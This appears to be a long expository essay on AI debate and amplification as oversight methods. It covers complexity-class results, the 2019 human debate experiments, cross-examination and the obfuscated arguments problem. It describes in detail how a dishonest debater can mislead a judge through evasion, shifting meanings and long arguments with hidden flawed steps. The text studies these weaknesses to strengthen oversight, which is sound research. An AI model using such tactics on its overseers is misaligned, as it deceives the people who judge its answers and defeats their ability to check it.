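Hubinger's *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020) compares these methods by generalizing the PSPACE argument for debate. A method "accesses" a complexity class if, for every problem in the class, Hugh has a polynomial-time strategy that makes every optimally trained model answer correctly. Six days later, *Weak HCH accesses EXP* assigned higher classes to several methods and gave an updated list.

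| Class | Problems it contains | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| P | solvable in polynomial time | imitating human answers |
| PSPACE | solvable with polynomial memory | debate |
| EXP | solvable in exponential time | amplification with weak HCH; approval-based amplification; recursive reward modeling; market making |
| NEXP | "yes" answers have proofs of up to exponential length, checkable in exponential time | debate with cross-examination |
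| R | solvable by some algorithm that always finishes, however long it takes | amplification with strong HCH; market making with pointers |

Each class contains the ones above it, and the entries are lower bounds, so a method might reach a larger class than the one in its row. In approval-based amplification, Hugh uses the model's help to rate its answers instead of writing answers for it to copy. Recursive reward modeling trains one model to predict the ratings of a person with AI help, and a second model to get high ratings from the first. Both methods become amplification if Hugh rates each answer by how close it is to the one he would have given with the same help.

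In weak HCH, questions and answers are ordinary text, short enough for Hugh to read. It reaches EXP by splitting a long computation into short questions. If a computer runs for 2¹⁰⁰ steps and uses far too much memory for anyone to write down, Hugh can still ask what is in one memory cell at one step, because even the last step's number has only 31 digits. The answer depends on a few facts about the previous step. Hugh asks copies of himself for those facts and applies the computer's rules to them. The copies do the same until they reach the starting state, which Hugh already knows.

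This tree is 2¹⁰⁰ levels deep. If each round of training adds one level, amplification would need about 10³⁰ rounds to build it. Irving and colleagues matched amplification with PSPACE because they allowed only polynomial depth. Unless PSPACE equals EXP, trees of polynomial depth cannot decide every problem in EXP.

The table compares debates of limited length with recursion of unlimited depth, so it doesn't show that consulting copies is inherently more powerful than debate. Chandra and colleagues' alternating machines also reach EXP when they have no time limit.

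Strong HCH also lets messages contain pointers to texts that may be too long to read. Hugh can open the part he needs and pass the rest on. He can therefore carry out one step of a computation that uses any amount of memory and leave the remaining steps to a copy, so strong HCH can solve every problem in R.

These results rely on strong assumptions. The models have unlimited computation, Hugh can consult them during training, and he follows a prescribed strategy without mistakes. In the market-making proofs, he also has to ignore every argument that doesn't have one of a few prescribed forms. Real people don't fit the polynomial-time model very well. One commenter on the classes post points out that he can solve small instances of an NP-complete problem but can't multiply a trillion numbers, even though multiplication is in P.

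Another objection in the same discussion is that no physical machine could carry out these optimal strategies, so arguments that the strategies are safe don't establish that real systems would be. One reply there is that knowing what happens at the optimum is still useful, much as a proof that a learning algorithm would eventually converge gives some reason to trust it. That seems right, but it supports preferring one design over another rather than trusting a particular trained system.

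### Whether the two definitions must agree

Even with optimal models, debate and HCH can give different answers for the same person, Hugh. The PSPACE results don't rule this out, because they assume that Hugh makes no mistakes. Suppose Hugh wants to know whether he can go to Bali in January, which requires three things to be true. All three are, but he would judge one of them false.

| Condition | True? | Hugh's ruling if it comes up | Does Hugh think to ask? |
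|---|---|---|---|
| His passport will arrive in time | yes | yes | yes |
| He can afford the trip | yes | yes | yes |
| He meets the vaccination rules | yes | no | no |

In HCH, Hugh asks one copy about the passport and another about the cost. Both say yes, so he correctly concludes that he can go.

In the debate, Alice says that he can go, and Bob picks one condition to dispute. Bob raises the vaccination rules, and Hugh misreads them. The value of the debate is therefore min(1, 1, 0) = 0, where 1 is a win for Alice, and the equilibrium answer is "no". If Hugh had understood the rules, the value would have been 1. HCH's answer would have been "yes" in either case.

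This example assumes that Alice has no reply that would correct Hugh's mistake. Irving and colleagues think optimal debaters would probably try to influence a judge's biases. They expect this to help if biases are easier to reduce than to amplify, and to do harm otherwise.

But the same feature of debate can also save Hugh from a wasted trip. Suppose he really does lack a required vaccination and would recognize this if someone brought it up. HCH's answer is still "yes", because none of the copies thinks to check. In the debate, Bob brings it up and wins, this time with the correct answer.

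HCH can also make Hugh's mistakes, but only on questions that he or his copies ask. If he had asked about all three conditions, he would have wrongly concluded that he couldn't go, just as in the debate. Some strategies do ask about every case. For example, to find out whether any number up to 2⁶⁴ has a rare property, Hugh could keep halving the range until a separate copy checks each number. If he would wrongly accept even one of them, the copies would pass that "yes" up to Hugh, and HCH would give the same false answer as debate.

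## Cross-examination and the problem of ambiguous claims

In most arguments, a debater can change what a phrase means partway through, unlike in the debate over primes, where "6–10" means the same thing to Alice, Bob and the judge. A team at OpenAI ran into this problem in 2019 when it had people play the debaters. Its solution, cross-examination, also lets debate settle more questions in theory, but it may leave the game without an equilibrium.

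### The experiments of 2019

*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes the team's work in the second half of that year. Two people who understood a physics problem played the debaters. One argued honestly for the correct answer, and the other argued for a clearly worse one. A judge who knew less physics had at most ten minutes to read the debate and pick a side. The team wanted judges to find the correct answer more than 90% of the time.

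The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that require little mathematics but a careful understanding of the concepts. One is about what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The level stays the same because a floating object displaces its own weight in water, and melting doesn't change the ice's weight. The team looked for questions like this one, which the debaters were sure how to answer but smart judges often got wrong. A question about slinkies caused difficulty because nobody could explain why they behave as they do, even though videos showed what happens.

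In an interview with Filan on the podcast AXRP, Barnes says that "experiments" is a slightly strong word for this work. People played the game to win, and the team changed the rules when dishonesty worked.

In early free-form debates, the debaters took turns writing up to 350 characters, and online workers judged the transcripts. The team then switched to smart, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate, but the results were still unreliable.

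One reason was that dishonest debaters evaded questions. In a debate about an iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice varied in density. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand and asked a different question. The judge had trouble keeping track of which objections the debaters had answered. Dishonest debaters also gained control of the framing by breaking the problem down in a misleading way, then making claims that were each true but together led to the wrong answer.

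Closer reading would not have solved this. As Barnes tells Filan, a listener who hears two physicists accuse each other of a mistake cannot tell which accusation to look into. The debaters do know, so the rules should use their knowledge.

### Structured rules

The team's later rules divide the debate into rounds.

1. One debater defends a claim and the other defends an objection to it.
2. Both simultaneously write an argument made up of two to four supporting claims. Each has 250 characters.
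3. Both then raise objections to the other's argument, again within 250 characters.
4. Each debater concedes or challenges the objections to their own argument.
5. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round.
6. When no challenged objection remains, or the debate reaches its maximum depth, the judge decides the current round. Whoever wins that round wins the whole debate.

Both debaters have to build an argument as well as attack one, so neither can control the framing by going first. As a hard test, the team let the dishonest debater choose which objection to pursue. In training, nobody would know which debater was dishonest. Barnes told Filan about an alternative in which a debater gives up a small part of their score to choose. An honest debater who knows where the mistake is will recover those points by winning. A dishonest debater facing a sound argument can keep giving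 up points but will never reach a mistake.

The judge assumes that at least one debater is perfectly honest. A debater caught in a lie therefore loses, and the judge can accept anything both sides agree on. The assumption may be false, but Barnes and colleagues argue that this doesn't affect optimal play. If the judge favors honesty over every dishonest strategy more than half the time, honesty is the best strategy, no matter how the judge treats a debate between two liars. But they worry that a system in training would get no reward for becoming slightly less dishonest.

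### True in one sense, useful in another

These rules exposed a new weakness. A debater limited to 250 characters can't define many terms, and each round drops most of the previous round's context.

Suppose Alice argues for Y by claiming that X is true and that X implies Y. But X has two meanings. In one sense it is true but doesn't imply Y, and in the other it implies Y but is false. If Bob attacks the claim that X is true, Alice says she meant the true sense. If he attacks the claim that X implies Y, she says she meant the other sense. Both defenses work because the debate follows only one of them.

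This happened in the iceberg debates. One debater argued that when the air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. Here X is "the iceberg's displacement increases" and Y is "the water spills over". For example, 90 kilograms of ice with a 20-liter air bubble below the waterline floats by displacing 90 liters of water. Then the air escapes and water fills the hole.

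| Volume below the waterline | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ice | 70 liters | 90 liters |
| Air | 20 liters | 0 liters |
| Total | 90 liters | 90 liters |

If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but the water level depends on the total displacement, which stays the same. If "the iceberg" includes the air, an increase in displacement would make the water spill over, but the displacement doesn't increase.

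The prime count has a similar problem if the debaters are careless about ranges. Suppose Alice claims there are five primes up to 10, when there are four. She says that three are no greater than 5, which is true, and that two are "between 5 and 10".

| Does "between 5 and 10" include 5? | Primes in the range | Is her count of two correct? | Do her parts support a total of five? |
|---|---|---|---|
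| Yes | 5 and 7 | yes | no, because both parts count 5 |
| No | 7 | no | yes, if both counts were correct |

Asking Alice which meaning she intends works when there are only two meanings and Bob has room for the question. But "displacement" in the iceberg debate could also refer to the water that the ice's weight displaces, or even to displaced air. If the judge can't read enough text to rule out all but one meaning, Alice can always leave two possible. The judge can't rule against every ambiguous debater, because honest debaters also have to use short, imprecise descriptions.

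### A computation too large to describe

Barnes and colleagues connect this problem to the limit of PSPACE. The earlier halving argument worked because Alice could write out the computer's entire state at the midpoint. She can't do this if the computer runs for 2ⁿ steps and its state is longer than the whole transcript. For example, if the state has 10,000 bits and Alice has room for 1,000, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ states but only 2¹⁰⁰⁰ descriptions, so the average description has to cover at least 2⁹⁰⁰⁰ states.

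The opening round is still manageable if the starting state and Alice's claimed final state are simple enough to write out. The starting state determines the true midpoint. If the computation can also run backwards, Alice's false final state determines a different midpoint. The two midpoints differ in at least one bit, and Bob asks her for that bit. If her answer matches the true midpoint, the error is in the second half; otherwise, it is in the first half.

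After another round or two, Alice has only a vague description of the state at each end of the disputed stretch. Exponentially many midpoints may follow from some reading of the first description, and exponentially many others may lead to some reading of the second, even if no midpoint does both. Alice can decide what her description meant after Bob has chosen a half, and Bob can't find the faulty half with a polynomial number of questions.

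### Questioning an earlier copy

Barnes first thought of making debaters write down in advance every claim they might need. She tells Filan that this was hopeless because an opponent could ask about far too many things. The solution grew out of a conversation with Chelsea Voss, who suggested questioning a version of the debater that doesn't know what happened later.

1. Alice makes a claim, and the system saves a copy of her at that moment.
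2. Later, Bob writes a question about the claim in at most 200 characters.
3. The copy answers, also in at most 200 characters, without having seen anything that happened after the claim.
4. Bob can repeat the question to perhaps ten fresh copies and choose which answers to quote.
5. He uses the answers to decide what to attack, and shows them to the judge if Alice later says something different.

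Bob can question Alice as she was right after she made a claim. This is impossible with people, but *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* points out that with a language model it only requires running the model again with the later messages removed from its context. Alice's claim then means whatever she would have said it meant at that point. The questioning happens outside the main debate, so it takes none of the judge's time until Bob quotes from it.

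In the iceberg debate, Bob asks whether "displacement" covers the air or only the ice. The copy doesn't know which step Bob will attack, so it can't choose the more convenient meaning. If it says "only the ice", Bob attacks the step from displacement to spilling. If it says "ice and air", he attacks the claim that displacement increases.

If Alice's copies choose at random between two equally likely answers, ten copies will all agree only about 0.2% of the time. The rest of the time, Bob can show the judge a contradiction. If nine answers in ten are the same, Bob can treat the common answer as her meaning, because he will easily find a copy that gives it.

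Bob also has to predict what Alice's copies will say. Barnes and colleagues assume that he can because both debaters are copies of one model and each knows everything the other knows. A commenter on their post objected that two identical people racing to solve different puzzles would each know little about the other's puzzle. Someone replied that the debaters would share their internal calculations as well as their trained parameters, but acknowledged that this detail is uncertain.

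Alice might refuse to choose a meaning. Bob can then rephrase the question and quote her refusals. Barnes and colleagues hope this is enough, but they think some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat the method. They say cross-examination looked promising in several practical examples, but they give no accuracy figure for debates under the new rules.

They also propose substitutes for human debaters. In one, if a debater's answer surprises the opponent, the debate goes back to the original claim, the debater commits to a meaning, and the debate continues from there. In another, each debater has a partner who leaves the room. If Alice's answer seems to depend on later events, Bob can challenge it, and her partner answers the same question from the earlier context. Bob's partner then guesses which answer is Alice's, and a correct guess wins the debate. A commenter points out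 that a blind guess succeeds half the time, so any team with less than an even chance of winning should challenge.

### How the reach rises to NEXP

According to Barnes and colleagues, cross-examination extends the reach of optimal debate from PSPACE to NEXP. A map-coloring problem shows where the extra power comes from. Suppose a map has 2¹⁰⁰ countries, a short rule determines whether any two share a border, and we want to know whether three colors are enough to color the map so that no neighbors match. A valid coloring would prove that they are, but it would be a list of 2¹⁰⁰ colors, which is too long for anyone to write down.

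Alice claims that a valid coloring exists. Bob picks a border and asks one copy of Alice for the color of the country on one side and another copy for the color of its neighbor. Each country's number has at most 31 digits, so the questions are short. The judge checks that the countries share a border and compares the two colors. Bob wins if the colors match.

If a valid coloring exists, Alice can choose one at the start and have all her copies answer from it, so Bob never finds two neighboring regions with the same color. If none exists, any coloring she chooses gives at least one pair of neighbors the same color. Bob has unlimited computation and knows how she will answer, so he can ask about that pair immediately.

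Bob can still catch her if her copies answer at random. He can consider the coloring that gives each country the color her copies name most often. This coloring also has a border with the same color on both sides. If Bob asks one copy about the country on one side and another copy about the country on the other, each names that color at least a third of the time, so both name it at least one time in nine. If he questions 50 pairs, the chance that he never gets a match is at most (8/9)⁵⁰, or about 0.3%.

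Barnes and colleagues give a similar argument for the computation that was too large to describe. Bob takes the value that Alice's copies would give most often for each bit of each state. He then keeps halving the computation as if she had written those values down, until the dispute is about a single step. The judge can read the few bits this step uses. If Alice gives the values her copies would give, the step breaks the computer's rules, and if she gives different values, Bob cites the copies' answers to show that she contradicts them.

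Cross-examination in effect lets Bob point to any entry in an exponentially long document that nobody has to write out. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also use the term "cross-examination" for their gate-by-gate debate, but the power of that version stays at PSPACE, apart from what the advice string adds.

NEXP is a lower bound. If Alice and Bob swap roles, the same game determines whether a map can't be colored, and nobody knows whether all questions of that kind are in NEXP.

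Complexity theorists already knew that questioning isolated witnesses has this power. In a multi-prover interactive proof, a polynomial-time judge who can toss coins questions several provers. The provers can plan together beforehand but can't communicate once the questions start. The problems that such proofs can settle form the class MIP, and by a well-known theorem, MIP = NEXP. As in a debate with cross-examination, a prover can't adapt its answer to a question it hasn't heard.

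But all the provers in MIP want the judge to say "yes", so none of them will point out an error. If the judge checked random borders on the map, it would almost always miss a single bad one. The proof of MIP = NEXP solves this by having the provers encode their answers so that any error shows up in many places. A debate doesn't need this encoding, because Bob knows where the error is and can point the judge to it.

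This difference matters when the judge is a person, because a person's check can't be written as an exact formula. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* notes that two related theorems about proofs without an opponent fail when the computation consults a black box, and uses competing debaters instead.

Barnes stresses to Filan that the NEXP result applies to questions whose answers both debaters know. No real model could solve every problem in NEXP. Cross-examination doesn't help with an argument so large that neither debater can find its flaw.

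### A game that may have no equilibrium

A dishonest Alice needs her copies to agree without Bob being able to predict their answers. Barnes and colleagues think the game with cross-examination therefore has no equilibrium. They compare it to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two. Teammates must make the same move or their team loses, and they can't coordinate without the other team knowing.

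Suppose this game had an equilibrium, and that the result is a draw if neither team's members match each other's moves. Either team could break even by using the same strategy as its opponent, so both must have an expected payoff of zero. Neither team can always play the same move, because the other would always play the move that beats it. So each team's members must fail to match with some probability m greater than zero.

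If one team always makes the same move, it gains m from the other team's failures to match. When the other team matches, the payoffs for rock, paper and scissors average to zero, so at least one of these moves has an expected payoff of m or more. That is better than zero, so the supposed equilibrium is not one. For example, if both members of a team choose each move a third of the time, an opposing team that always plays rock wins seven games in nine and loses one.

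The guarantee that every finite zero-sum game has a value assumes that each player can coordinate their own moves. In *Imperfect-Recall Games*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024) study players who forget what they did earlier, including agents with several copies that don't know what the others know. In one example, a soccer player chooses left or right twice before a penalty kick, but forgets the first choice before making the second. She scores only if her choices match and the goalkeeper jumps the other way. This game has no Nash equilibrium, and they prove that even deciding whether a game with imperfect recall has one is computationally hard.

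A very small debate has the same problem. Alice claims that two colors are enough for three countries that all border one another, which is false. Bob may pick one border and ask one copy of Alice for the color of the country on one side and a second copy for the color of the country on the other. He wins if the colors match. If Alice has to commit to a strategy first, she should have each copy toss a coin, and Bob wins half the time. She can't do better, because with two colors her strategy can't favor different colors for every pair of countries, and Bob can ask about a pair where it doesn't. If Bob has to commit first, he should choose a border at random. Alice can then use a coloring with only one bad border, and Bob wins a third of the time. The order of commitment would make no difference if this debate had an equilibrium, so it has none.

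In a game this small, Bob could be allowed to ask about all three countries, but he can't ask about all 2¹⁰⁰ countries on a larger map. If he has to commit to his questions first on such a map, Alice may be able to put her bad borders where he is unlikely to look, and "yes" wins. If she has to commit to her coloring first, he can ask about a bad border, and "no" wins. So for a false claim, the equilibrium answer may be undefined unless the rules fix who commits first. The argument for NEXP assumes Bob knows how Alice's copies will answer, which means she commits first. A true claim doesn't have this problem, since Alice wins with a valid coloring whoever commits first.

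A secret shared by Alice's copies would restore the equilibrium. *Computational Game Solving* (2021), a set of lecture notes, explains that teammates who can't talk can still randomize together if they share a signal such as a clock. Each rock-paper-scissors team could then act as one player and choose each move a third of the time. But in a debate, a shared secret would help Alice lie, because she could choose at random among colorings with bad borders in different places, and Bob would no longer know where to look.

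*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* keeps cross-examination but doesn't depend on an equilibrium existing. It requires that the honest debater can beat any opponent more often than not, which is enough to define a winning answer. In one of its protocols, Alice writes out an entire computation before Bob points to an error, so he can read her commitments instead of predicting them. Alice can do this because the computation has polynomial length, whereas the coloring of the large map is too long for anyone to write out.

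Prover-estimator debate, a later protocol, has no cross-examination or counterarguments, and its guarantee applies in equilibrium. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, asks whether an improved protocol could bring both features back without losing the advantages of prover-estimator debate, and whether techniques from multi-prover proofs could help.

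## Obfuscated arguments: flaws that neither debater can find

Cross-examination stops a debater from changing what her words mean, but it does nothing against a debater who commits to every step of a false argument without knowing which step is wrong. Her copies will all give the same answers, and none of them could identify the flaw. Barnes and Christiano described this as the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update* in December 2020. They had encountered it in the physics debates and had no fix for it.

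### A false argument and its honest twin

Suppose Alice defends a conclusion that both debaters know is false. Her argument is obfuscated if it has so many steps, and so few flawed ones, that a simple search would probably miss the flaws, and if neither debater knows where they are. Bob can truthfully say of any single step only that it has a small chance of being wrong.

Now suppose that Alice's conclusion is true and both debaters know it. Her argument is still very long, and a few mistakes anywhere in it would invalidate it. Bob lies and says that the argument must contain mistakes but that he can't tell where they are.

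| | Alice's conclusion is false | Alice's conclusion is true |
|---|---|---|
| What Alice says | every step is very probably right | every step is very probably right |
| What Bob says | some step is wrong, but I can't find it | some step is wrong, but I can't find it |
| What the judge finds at a random step | almost always no mistake | never a mistake |
| Who is honest | Bob | Alice |

If one step in a million is wrong, a judge who checks 1,000 random steps has a 0.1% chance of finding it. To find it 95% of the time, he would have to check 950,000 steps. Accepting every long argument in which he finds no mistake would let Alice defend almost anything, while rejecting them all would make honest debaters lose whenever a true answer takes a long argument to defend. In the discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Barnes says she always saw the loss of honest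 arguments as the real difficulty, since a judge can avoid being fooled by ignoring anything that might be obfuscated.

The problem also requires that the honest debater can't convince the judge that a flaw, if there were one, would have been easy to find. It might not have been easy to find, or the honest debater might be unsure whether it would have been. The debater might also know this only from having worked through many similar problems, and that experience is hard to turn into an argument.

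Irving and colleagues already knew that optimal play could be too hard to compute. Barnes and Christiano then observed that a dishonest person can often create this situation in an ordinary debate while appearing to play honestly. Amplification has the same weakness. If Hugh's question gets split into subquestions that the model can't answer, the resulting tree may look just like a good one until someone expands all of it.

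### RSA-2048

RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number, the product of two large primes that nobody is known to have found. Suppose Alice claims that it is prime. Bob can show that she is wrong by using the Miller–Rabin test, which can quickly reveal that a number is composite without finding its factors. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* uses this test in its version of the example. Bob reports the result and gives a two-part proof that the test is reliable. The first part shows that a certain lemma is true, and the second shows that the lemma implies the test is right when it calls a number composite.

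Alice replies that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below some number X, and none between X and its square root. She can ignore larger numbers because a composite number always has a prime factor no larger than its square root. Exactly one of her two claims is therefore false, and she picks X so that both debaters think the factor is equally likely to be on either side of it.

Bob has to choose which claim to attack. Alice then divides the range in that claim the same way, and after about 1,000 divisions they reach a single number. If Bob guesses each time, his chance of ending at the factor is around one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰. If he always knew which claim to attack, he would have an efficient way to find the factor, and nobody knows of one for ordinary computers.

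Alice can also turn Bob's complaint around. She says that his proof of the test contains a mistake somewhere, though she can't find it.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular trick would defeat a real debate. Bob can argue that a mistake in a short proof would be far easier to find than a factor of RSA-2048, so the failure to find a mistake supports his argument more than the failure to find a factor supports his opponent's. In her 2025 comments, Barnes adds that the debaters have mathematical concepts that let them quickly tell whether a proposed lemma is correct, but nothing similar for intervals that might contain a factor. A judge can't always rely on this contrast, because mathematicians have sometimes believed false proofs for years.

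### One false leaf in a million

Barnes and Christiano also give a construction in formal logic that needs no cryptography. X ⇒ Y means "if X, then Y", which is false only when X is true and Y is false.

Alice wants to defend a false claim, F. She picks a statement A that both debaters think is 50% likely to be true, and claims both A and A ⇒ F, which together imply F. Her mistake is claiming A if A is false, and claiming A ⇒ F if A is true.

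To support any claim P further, she picks a fresh statement B, again 50% likely, and claims:

1. B ⇒ P
2. (B ⇒ P) ⇒ P

Together, these two claims imply P. If P is true, both are true whatever B is. If P is false, exactly one is false, and B determines which.

Suppose Alice supports A with B, and A ⇒ F with another statement, C. She now has four claims at the bottom of her argument, and only one is false.

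| Is A true? | Is the new statement true? | The only false claim |
|---|---|---|
| no | B is true | B ⇒ A |
| no | B is false | (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A |
| yes | C is true | C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |
| yes | C is false | (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |

Each row is equally likely. Each further level doubles the number of leaves, the claims at the bottom of the tree, but exactly one leaf is still false. At depth 20 there are 1,048,576 leaves, so a random descent reaches the false one about once in a million tries. If Alice instead starts from a true claim and supports it with numbered pairs like the one above, every leaf is true.

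Bob's ignorance matters because he only has to judge the 20 statements on the path he follows, not every statement in the tree. If he could judge each of them correctly 90% of the time, he would reach the false leaf in 12% of debates, and at 99% he would reach it in 82%. So Alice needs statements that neither debater can settle, and in a debate about icebergs they also have to sound relevant to icebergs.

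Barnes and Christiano's informal recipe tries to meet both requirements. Alice picks a subclaim that is probably true if her answer is right, and about 50% likely if it is wrong. The subclaim should sound like something an honest debater would say and should help her case if the judge assumes it. After enough repetitions, either she is defending something true or she has collected many useful falsehoods that she is allowed to assume. In 2025, Barnes wrote that she found it "definitely plausible" that this recipe fails for arbitrary claims, given fairly weak assumptions about how the debaters' knowledge is structured.

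### A count that is obviously wrong

Both debaters can learn from a heuristic estimate that a count is wrong, yet get no help from it in finding the error. For example, a hash function scrambles a number into a string of bits that looks like a series of coin tosses. If we treat the bits as coin tosses, each number has a one in 2⁹⁰ chance of producing a string that begins with 90 zeros, so we would estimate that 2¹⁰, or 1,024, of the first 2¹⁰⁰ numbers do.

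Alice says there are none. If the outputs behave like coin tosses, the probability that she is right is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. She splits the range in half, as in the prime count, and claims zero for each half. In the early rounds Bob can safely challenge either half, because both almost certainly contain some of these numbers. But after ten rounds the disputed range has only 2⁹⁰ numbers and an estimated one example, and the estimate gives him no reason to prefer either half. Finding an example by trial would take about 2⁹⁰ attempts, or 39 billion years at a billion attempts per second.

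If the question is instead about strings that begin with 110 zeros, the estimate falls to about 0.001, so "none" is very probably correct. The debate looks the same as before and ends at a number without the property. The judge could distinguish the two cases if he accepted the estimate, but Bob can't prove the estimate step by step. People believe that a good hash function behaves like coin tosses mainly because many attempts to find a pattern in it have failed.

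### What the physics debates showed

As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, they could build arguments of this kind for all the physics questions they had been studying. They published example trees for problems about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. They saw no easy way to find the flaw in these trees except to look at every claim, and the early branches didn't indicate which half of the tree contained it.

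Obfuscated arguments can be hard to tell apart from honest ones. They don't reflect how anyone would arrive at the answer, but an honest expert often relies on intuition and then has to construct an explicit argument that looks nothing like her own reasoning. Honest arguments can also be long. One already had around 30 claims with less than half of it written out. Another, about three icebergs, had more than 20 claims and had reached the bottom in only one branch. The honest debater would probably have lost if the judge had ruled on one of those claims. To avoid this, she would have had to rebuild that part of the argument around all the forces on the iceberg, including its buoyancy in air.

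Even at the leaves, the two sides' largest disagreement was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favor the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

The threshold is high partly because of how debaters should be scored on probabilities. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the liar says 99.99%. If the debater whose figure is closer to the outcome wins, the liar wins 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano therefore use a scoring rule based on the logarithm of the probability that a debater gave to the outcome. Under this rule, the liar scores 0.02 points more than an honest debater who says 98% if the claim is true, but 5.3 points less if it is false, and so does worse on average. But if the honest debater says 99.9% and the liar says 96%, a judge who scores them by his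 own beliefs favors the honest figure only if he is more than about 98.9% sure that the claim is true. A layperson will rarely be that sure of anything in a physics problem.

This evidence is suggestive at best. Barnes tells Filan that the team wrote several obfuscated arguments, looked them over and judged that someone with practice could become good at making them. She says they had not "robustly experimentally shown" this, and that other people needn't be convinced. She might find an argument about mechanics a bit fishy because energy arguments are usually simpler, but in quantum physics she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looks like. When a commenter asked whether the team had shown the trees to other experts, the answer was "not systematically". The tactic's value was also less clear in free-form debates, where a dishonest debater has easier ways to confuse the judge.

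The honest debaters may also have played badly. Barnes suggested in 2025 that they could perhaps have built more robust arguments from independent lines of evidence. Irving says in the same discussion that scalable oversight experiments since those debates have been too underpowered to detect the obfuscated arguments problem.

### From PSPACE and NEXP to MA

The PSPACE and NEXP results assume debaters with unlimited computation, which no real system has. Barnes and Christiano had hoped that even if the full argument in human terms was exponentially long, a capable model would represent the problem compactly and could unpack just the parts a judge needed to see.

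They came to see this as too optimistic. They argue that if the honest debater's computation is limited, the judge can essentially trust only conclusions that someone could verify with that amount of computation. For debaters that run in polynomial time, these are the conclusions in MA (Merlin-Arthur), where Merlin supplies a proof of polynomial length and Arthur checks it in polynomial time with the help of coin tosses. MA contains NP and lies within the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, so on this view most of what the extra turns seemed to add is lost.

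MA describes what the judge can check. It doesn't guarantee that a polynomial-time debater can find a proof that Arthur would accept, although the debater might have learned one in training. Barnes and Christiano present the limit as an analogy from complexity theory and don't prove that it applies to every possible protocol. Prover-estimator debate is an attempt to avoid the problem by adding a condition on the arguments.

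The limit matters outside mathematics because experts can often be justifiably 90% confident in an answer without being able to write an argument that would justify that confidence to a layperson. An expert's concepts keep her reasoning short, and an argument that doesn't use them may be so long that even she couldn't find a mistake in it.

### Which equilibrium the definition needs

Obfuscated arguments can make the ideal value of the debate game differ from its bounded value. The ideal value, v(q), allows every strategy, while the bounded value allows only strategies that the debaters have enough computation to carry out. Suppose Alice claims that RSA-2048 is prime, and the judge rules only on the last number in dispute. The ideal value is 0, because a Bob with unlimited computation can find a factor and steer the dispute to it. If Bob can only guess, Alice wins almost every debate, and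 the bounded value is close to 1.

But a limit on running time doesn't define a bounded value for a single number such as RSA-2048. Some very short program has that number's factors written into it and can play perfectly within the limit, so it counts as an allowed strategy even though nobody knows which program it is. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* rules this out by defining its game over questions drawn at random, since no short program can store the factors of every number that might come up. The result is a value for the whole population of questions, not for RSA-2048 in particular.

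The definition of idealized judgment therefore needs the ideal equilibrium. The definition is supposed to give the judge's conclusion after hearing every relevant argument, and the factor of RSA-2048 is relevant whether or not anyone has found it. A bounded equilibrium would change whenever someone built a stronger model or a better factoring algorithm, but it would be odd to say that the judge's idealized opinion had changed too.

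Obfuscated arguments weaken the link between the equilibrium answer and any debate that someone can run. They don't refute the definition, because expanding the whole debate would expose the false argument. But a debate between limited systems might not expose it. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) treats obfuscated arguments as the main way trained debaters could depart from the result they are supposed to reproduce.

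Limits on computation can also help. If a judge would wrongly accept one number in 2⁹⁰, an Alice with unlimited computation can find it, but a real Alice may never do so. The bounded game can then give a true answer where the ideal game gives a false one.

### Should Bob have found the flaw?

Bob's most natural response is to start a second debate about whether anyone could be expected to find the flaw. A commenter who suggested this to Barnes and Christiano was told that it was the obvious next step. The concern was that experts often struggle to defend their reasons for finding an argument suspicious. An expert may only be able to say that she has solved many physics problems and that this approach tends to make things messy.

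*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explores testing Alice instead. Bob secretly picks two primes, multiplies them and asks a fresh copy of Alice which intervals contain a factor of the product. If she claims to know and is wrong, he can prove it because he chose the factors. The test works only if Alice can't tell Bob's number from the ones in real debates.

Bob can't always prepare such a test. To produce a number whose hash begins with 90 zeros, he would have to do the same hopeless search as before. He could easily pick a number, hash it and ask Alice to work backwards from the result, but that is a different problem.

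Alice can also say that she doesn't know. When a commenter raised this, the reply was that her ignorance would count against her only if the test problem and the original problem were related in difficulty. Nobody had found a useful way to formalize that relation.

Another idea in the same discussion is to give one debater more time and see whether the result changes. This should work for many "find the best X" tasks, where Alice gives the best answer she has found so far and more effort would find a better one. It helps little with factoring, where years of extra work may produce nothing until the factor appears.

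### Arguments that survive a few mistakes

The judge can trust an argument more if a false conclusion would require many false steps. Suppose an argument has a million steps and fails only if at least 10,000 of them are wrong. If it fails, checking 300 random steps will find a mistake about 95% of the time.

For example, suppose Alice says that 60% of the hash function's outputs begin with a zero, when only half do. At least one in ten of her claims about single numbers must then be false, so random descent catches her at least one time in ten, even if Bob doesn't know where the errors are. But when she said that no output begins with 90 zeros, almost all her claims about single numbers were true, so random descent would almost never catch her.

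Barnes and Christiano accept that debate can work for arguments like this, but believe many important decisions can't be justified by arguments that are either this robust or short enough to search. A mathematical proof usually fails if one step fails, and so does a safety argument that depends on ruling out every way a plan could go wrong. In her 2025 comments, Barnes describes a trade-off between robustness and length. Whether debate works depends on how quickly it produces evidence about who is lying.

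### Easier questions and experiments

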